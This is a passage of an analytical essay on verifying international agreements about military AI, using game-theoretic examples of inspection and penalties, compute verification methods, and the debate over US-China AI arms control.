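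These summits illustrate the type-shift problem. The United States endorsed the 2024 document but declined to endorse the 2026 one after a change of government. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that China endorsed the first document, in 2023, but neither of its successors. He calls China's position on autonomous weapons ambiguous because China has sometimes supported a ban while its armed forces have sought AI that can identify and strike targets.

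The United States has also led a declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 countries joined it, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). But CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes the declaration as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework, so breaking it would carry no legal penalty.

A law binds a government more than a statement does. A US president can drop a policy alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) warned that such promises depend on time and circumstance. The United States has since put the principle into its defence legislation for 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Presidents Biden and Xi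 also agreed in late 2024 that AI should not have authority over nuclear decisions, but no legislature has approved that understanding.

Rivals also have to check what a promise covers. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets to commanders. A state could follow such a policy exactly while funding the system that most worried its rival. Public descriptions of a policy can also overstate what it promises. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that the directive does not contain. A rival that relied on their summaries would wrongly believe that the United States had committed itself to that requirement.

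Companies can send costly signals too. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes matching messages from government and industry as a powerful combination, but in February 2026 those messages conflicted in the United States. Hiebert recounts that the AI company Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until it could ensure that they would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and made a deal with its competitor OpenAI the same day. Anthropic's refusal was a credible signal of its own intentions because it was costly, but the Pentagon's response would have done little to reassure a rival about the US government's. An OpenAI official said that its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them out of the weapons. That limit resembles a foreclosure guarantee, though a model in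 the cloud can still recommend targets.

A binding treaty could penalise states for breaking their promises, but governments have not agreed on one. United Nations talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new round is meant to produce rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents.

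## Making false displays unprofitable: inspection, penalties and disclosure

A treaty can penalise a false display only if somebody discovers it. In the worked example, let π be the chance that inspectors expose a false display before the receiver responds, and F the extra loss the deceiver then suffers, perhaps through sanctions. We assume for now that inspection is free and that inspectors never accuse an honest sender.

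A strike type that displays support gets 8 if the inspectors miss the disguise and the receiver holds. If they expose it, the receiver counter-builds and the strike type gets 3.2 − F. Its average payoff is

8(1 − π) + (3.2 − F)π = 8 − 4.8π − πF.

Openness is worth 4, so a state no longer gains from the disguise once π, the share of false displays that inspectors expose, reaches 4/(4.8 + F), where F is the penalty. Without a penalty, inspectors have to expose 83% of false displays. A penalty of 4 lowers that to 45%.

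### How good inspection has to be

The table shows the share of false displays that inspectors must expose before every strike type prefers openness.

| Penalty F | Budget of 10 | Budget of 20 | Budget of 10, exposure comes after the receiver's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 93% | Impossible |
| 2 | 59% | 78% | Impossible |
| 4 | 45% | 68% | 100% |
| 8 | 31% | 53% | 50% |

A richer state is harder to deter because it has more drones to protect, while the penalty stays the same. Exposure is much less useful once the receiver has decided to hold, because the deceiver then keeps the full value of its 8 units and only the penalty can deter it. Exposure by a defector, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme, can easily come that late.

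A penalty also deters a deceiver only if the deceiver expects it to be imposed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, observes that Washington is usually reluctant to act on other countries' violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If a deceiver expects to receive a penalty of 4 only half the times it is caught, the expected penalty falls to 2, and inspectors have to expose 59% of false displays to deter it, instead of 45%.

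A receiver could instead make openness more attractive. Suppose it responds to a declared strike programme with a smaller counter-build, which costs 2 and leaves the programme 60% of its value. An open strike type then gets 6, and inspectors need to expose only 42% of false displays to deter them, even without a penalty. But the receiver now loses 8 to each open strike programme (6 in harm and 2 in cost), as much as it loses to a successful disguise. A full counter-build would have kept the loss to 7, so the receiver would be tempted to break its word and build one once a sender had declared its programme, and a sender who foresees this will not declare it.

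### When more deception gives better results

At q = 0.8 without inspection, 42% of strike types disguise themselves. If inspectors expose 60% of false displays but there is no penalty, all strike types disguise themselves, yet every player does better than without inspection.

Suppose 100 senders, 80 of them strike types, all display support. Inspectors expose 48 of the strike types. The other 32 remain alongside 20 honest support types, so 61.5% of the remaining displays are false. The receiver holds if this share is at most 62.5%, so it holds against all 52. A strike type gets 8 − 4.8 × 0.6 = 5.12 on average, compared with 4 if it were open. A support type gets its full 10. The receiver loses 6.2 to each exposed strike type and 8 to each undetected one, an average of 5.54 across all 100 senders.

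The next table keeps q at 0.8 and F at zero.

| Exposure probability π | Strike types that deceive | Strike type's payoff | Support type's payoff | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 4 | 5 | 5.93 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 4 | 5.43 | 5.82 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 4 | 6 | 5.67 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 5.12 | 10 | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 4.16 | 10 | 5.25 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 4 | 10 | 5.60 |

Deception becomes more common at first because inspection makes the displays that pass it more trustworthy. Inspectors catch some of the strike types making false displays, so more strike types can attempt them before the receiver becomes suspicious. A government that judged inspection by the number of false displays would conclude that it was making things worse, even though honest states and the receiver were both gaining. It would do better to measure how much harm the strike programmes can do and how often honest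 states face a counter-build.

The receiver does worse here under complete honesty than when strike types disguise themselves. When π rises from 0.8 to 0.9, strike types give up the disguise and put the 2 units they had spent on it into drones, which increases the receiver's loss. The increase would be smaller if the logistics software also helped the drones.

The effect of inspection also depends on how suspicious the receiver is. At q = 0.4, the receiver holds with or without inspection, so inspection does not benefit support types. Exposing 60% of false displays still cuts the strike type's payoff from 8 to 5.12 and the receiver's loss from 3.2 to 2.77.

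The improvement at q = 0.8 is also fragile, since the false share of 61.5% is very close to the limit. If inspectors wrongly accuse one honest sender in ten, only 18 support types remain alongside the 32 undetected strike types. The false share rises to 64%, and the receiver no longer holds every time. The payoff to strike types falls back to 4, and the payoff to support types falls to 6.25. If inspectors expose 70% of false displays, the receiver still holds every time at the same rate of false alarms, and support types get 9.4. A penalty would make false alarms more serious, because it would sometimes fall on honest senders.

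### What else inspectors learn

Inspectors who check one thing usually see others, so assuming that inspection has no drawbacks is a simplification. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on arms when they could agree to limit them and let each other check. They find the usual answer, that the other side might cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access.

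In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another monitors it. The monitor can respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own, or the two can make a deal in which the monitor rewards restraint. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state that could arm will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − C.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can lose by forfeiting the deal, G is what it gains by becoming armed, and C is the cost of trying. The state forfeits the deal whether its attempt is detected or succeeds, because the monitor learns of a success at once.

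With made-up values of S = 10, G = 30 and C = 1, a state with a 20% chance of success will keep the deal if the monitor detects at least 38% of attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the monitor has to detect at least 71%. A technology that a state can convert quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which is a problem for deals covering software that can turn a supply drone into an attack drone.

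Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The deal must also meet a security requirement, because the monitor may learn from its access how to attack the state it is inspecting. Suppose inspectors could detect half of all attempts by visiting factories, but would have to enter military bases to detect 71%. If what they saw in the bases made an attack more attractive than the deal, the inspected state would refuse. A deal would then be possible if the minimum were 38%, but not if it were 71%.

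If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Good enough monitoring would catch cheating so early that the monitoring state would be no worse off than without a deal. Coe and Vaynman also show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden such work before. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was encouraging his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction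 as evidence that he still had something to hide.

Between the world wars, limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, unlike the naval treaties. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low British stocks had fallen. The French might then have doubted that Britain could defend them as promised.

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to intrusive inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), but restricted them to protect other secrets. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided that it could not accept them on its own territory. It proposed entering only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also came to suspect that their generals' secrecy was protecting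 waste and incompetence more than military strength.

The trade-off changes what a refusal implies in the worked example. Suppose inspection exposes 60% of false displays but also reveals secrets, which lowers the sender's payoff by x. At q = 0.8, inspection raises an honest support type's payoff from 5 to 10 before subtracting x, so it would accept inspection for x up to 5. A strike type gets 5.12 − x from a disguise that the inspectors may miss and 4 from openness, so it would accept inspection only for x up to 1.12.

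If inspection gives away very little, both types agree to it and observers learn nothing from their consent. If x is between 1.12 and 5, only support types agree, and consent becomes a costly signal. This works only if honest states have no more to lose from an inspection than dishonest ones, and Saddam had far more to lose than a leader who was safe at home.

### Checking chips, data centres and weapons

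Most proposals for verifying AI agreements deal with computing power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared uses of AI chips are what it says they are, and that it has no undeclared ones, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Six largely independent methods could help:

- security features built into the chips, which would keep records of what they had run;
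- network taps, which would copy the data passing between chips;
- sensors, such as power meters, which would show how hard the chips were working;
- programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary espionage.

The methods that rely on people could start soon, but how well they would work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods need years of development, and Baker and colleagues expect that until then a determined state could get round them.

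Counting chips is the easiest part of inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors could start checking chips by serial number in less than a year, and jointly watching data centre gates in less than two. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would record a cluster's network traffic so that both sides could check it later on equipment they trusted. Under a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones.

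Power meters have given some of the most encouraging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect training that an operator has hidden among declared work with finished models. With the best concealment method it found, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, and training needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result. In the worked example's terms, π is about 86%, slightly more than the 83% needed without a penalty, and k increases greatly.

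Yet a logistics model and a targeting model could have similar power profiles. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power use alone cannot even distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The two papers are consistent because the detector looks for training within work that the operator has declared to be something else.

Scale is another difficulty. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. But as Hickey pointed out, adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training it, so a state might turn a declared general model into a targeting system without using enough chips to attract attention. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly argues that, in law, a model becomes a weapon when somebody develops or deploys it for military effect, and that neither its architecture nor the computing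 power behind it determines whether it is one.

Inspectors would have to look at what surrounds the model to learn its purpose. The table shows what each kind of check might contribute. Its last two columns are inferences from the proposals and the history of inspections, not test results.

| What inspectors examine | What they could establish | Does it separate strike from support? | What else it might expose |
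|---|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers | Whether any chips are missing | No | The size of the state's computing force |
| Power use | Whether a cluster is training a model | No | How heavily, and when, the state uses it |
| Network traffic and chip records | Whether a cluster ran the declared code | Only if inspectors can also test the code and data | Technical methods |
| Models and training data | What a model has learned to do | Often | Targets, tactics and weaknesses |
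| Drones and launchers | Whether aircraft can carry weapons | Partly, since software can change later | Numbers, bases and designs |
| Staff | What managers asked them to build | Yes, if they tell the truth | Almost anything they know |

As Vaynman and Volpe expected, the checks that would reveal most about a programme's purpose also expose the most secrets. In their study, almost every technology that was both widely used and hard to tell from its civilian version remained outside arms control, and they place AI in the same "dead zone". They suggest that states instead agree on limits to behaviour, such as what their drones may do near a border. Rivals can see a violation without inspecting anyone's software, but only after it has happened.

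A better sensor might ease the trade-off, as one did for missiles. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a detector from the INF treaty that measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They know of no equivalent for AI. Researchers can sometimes trace how a model reaches its answers, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

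The closest thing to such a sensor would be a sealed computer that ran an agreed test on a secret model and reported only whether the model passed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and proposes chips that would enforce a promise themselves, for example not to develop technology that could disable another country's nuclear deterrent. Negotiators would still have to turn "no AI for attack" into a test that a machine could apply. They would also need hardware that neither side could tamper with and some assurance that the tested model was the one in the drones.

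### When disclosure makes things worse

The worked example suggests that the receiver would usually benefit if inspectors could overcome these obstacles and reveal every programme, but it leaves out states that arm out of fear. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, found that uncertainty can sometimes protect such a state and keep it from arming.

In one model of weapons inspections, a small power decides whether to try to acquire advanced weapons and whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. The small power may be "crazy", for instance willing to share its weapons with terrorists. An ordinary state that has weapons therefore has a reason to hide them,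 since revealing them could make it look crazy and provoke an attack.

Inspection can encourage arming, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the big power is a hawk with probability 10%, an opportunist with probability 50% and a dove with probability 40%. The small power loses 10 from an attack if it is unarmed and 6 if it is armed, and an attempt to arm succeeds half the time.

If inspectors reveal everything, and being armed does not make a state look crazy, an unarmed state faces attack 60% of the time and loses 6 on average. An armed state deters the opportunists and loses only 0.6. Arming successfully therefore saves 5.4, and an attempt that works half the time is worth 2.7. Under ambiguity, nobody can see the weapons, so they cannot deter anyone and help only once an attack has begun. They save 4 in at most 60% of cases, so an attempt with the same chance of success is worth at most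 1.2. A state would therefore pursue a programme that costs 2 under inspection but not under ambiguity.

The big power may prefer not to find out whether the small power is armed. Hawks and doves always prefer ambiguity, because knowing what the small power has would not change what they do, and they would rather it had no weapons. Opportunists want to know, and to find out they may accept a greater risk that the small power will arm. The small power can also lose from ambiguity, since some opportunists will attack it when it is armed, though knowing about its weapons would have deterred them.

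When weapons are so expensive that the small power would not build them even under inspection, Baliga and Sjöström agree with the conventional view that the big power has nothing to gain from ambiguity.

They also use Iraq as an example, but they read it differently from Coe and Vaynman. They argue that Saddam kept his enemies guessing to deter them, and they cite a report that he refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought doing so would invite attack. Coe and Vaynman reply that later research found no evidence for this theory and plenty against it. Iraq's behaviour supports Coe and Vaynman, because it obstructed inspectors almost only at sites connected with Saddam's own safety, and recordings of his meetings show officials worrying about his safety. A state that wanted only to keep its enemies guessing would have had less reason to be selective. The model may still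 describe other countries, such as Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

Disclosure can also reveal how close a race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), compares races in which rivals know each other's capability with races in which they do not. In both, each competitor divides its effort between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

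In a hypothetical race, the better performer always wins and the loser puts nothing into safety. The leader has a capability of 1. If its rival has 0.2, the leader can put almost 0.8 into safety and still win, which leaves a disaster risk of about 20%. If the rival has 0.9, the leader can put only about 0.1 into safety and the risk is about 90%. A leader is therefore likely to be less careful if it discovers that its rival is close than if it discovers that it is far ahead.

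Using an earlier model, Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities could make a race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues show that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. When luck also affects who wins, competitors gain less by cutting corners, and most spend more on safety once they know their position in the race, so public information is often safer than private. They also find that the race is more dangerous when a loser's unsafe system can cause a disaster, partly because competitors who are behind take more risks and partly because each side relies on the other's precautions.

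An inspector sent to check only whether a programme is for strike or support might easily report how advanced it is as well. If two states have similar programmes, this could speed up the race between them. An inspection that disclosed only the programme's purpose would avoid that danger, but a good test of what a model is for will probably also show how capable it is.

### The dispute over AI arms control

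Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a study of how to check such commitments. They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

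*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will race. Verification might be enough to prevent such a race because it removes that fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race even if it knew the other was holding back, so a treaty would also need penalties. The strike type's situation in the worked example is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains from a successful disguise whatever it believes about its rival's intentions.

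Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most forceful case against AI arms control agreements in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They predict that China would sign an agreement to slow the United States down, and then cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would enforce the rules at home, but the Chinese Communist Party would not. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to inspect, because the same model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a fraudulent email with no change in anyone's inventory. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise.

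Their point about inventories is strong, and it agrees with Vaynman and Volpe. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project, by contrast, would be easy to tell from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Both could be right, since a project that fills enormous data centres is easier to find than a change to a drone's software. A treaty on very large training runs may therefore be feasible even if nobody can verify a ban on AI for attack. Such a treaty would do little to help a government find out whether its neighbour's drones carried spare parts.

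The prediction of cheating is less decisive. Coe and Vaynman would reply that a monitor need not trust a state whose violations it can detect in time. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, but they acknowledge that the other parties knew about it and lacked the will to respond. British and French officials also believed that the intrusive supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked while it lasted. In the terms of the worked example, π was high for a time and F was close to zero. The case is a serious warning about enforcement, but it does not show that inspectors cannot find violations.

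Export controls face similar problems. Dodge and Hochberg describe an alleged scheme to disguise the destination of servers with restricted chips, and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. A state that can obtain chips in these ways can evade both export controls and a treaty that relies on counting chips. Controls have the advantage that the United States and its allies can impose them without China's consent, but controls limit how much a rival can build and do not reveal what it is building.

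The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Fujimoto and Benz want research on AI arms control but concede that it may be too early for agreements, and point to confidence-building measures, such as openness about military research, as another tool. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an even more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would give each other advance notice of very large training runs without limiting them. He argues that this would reduce surprise if neither side expected a small lead to become permanent. A state that did expect this would have little reason to warn its rival, so Daley partly accepts Dodge and Hochberg's view that the leader has less to gain.

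Even this kind of notice would run into the trade-off between transparency and security. Daley points out that better analysis by AI would help inspectors catch violations but also infer secrets from the same records. The inspected state would then restrict the records, leaving more doubt, which opponents of the agreement at home could use to demand closer inspection. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not figures from seismologists. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

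Such judgements can change when a new government takes over. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible by making a rival's next moves less certain. States that had expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.
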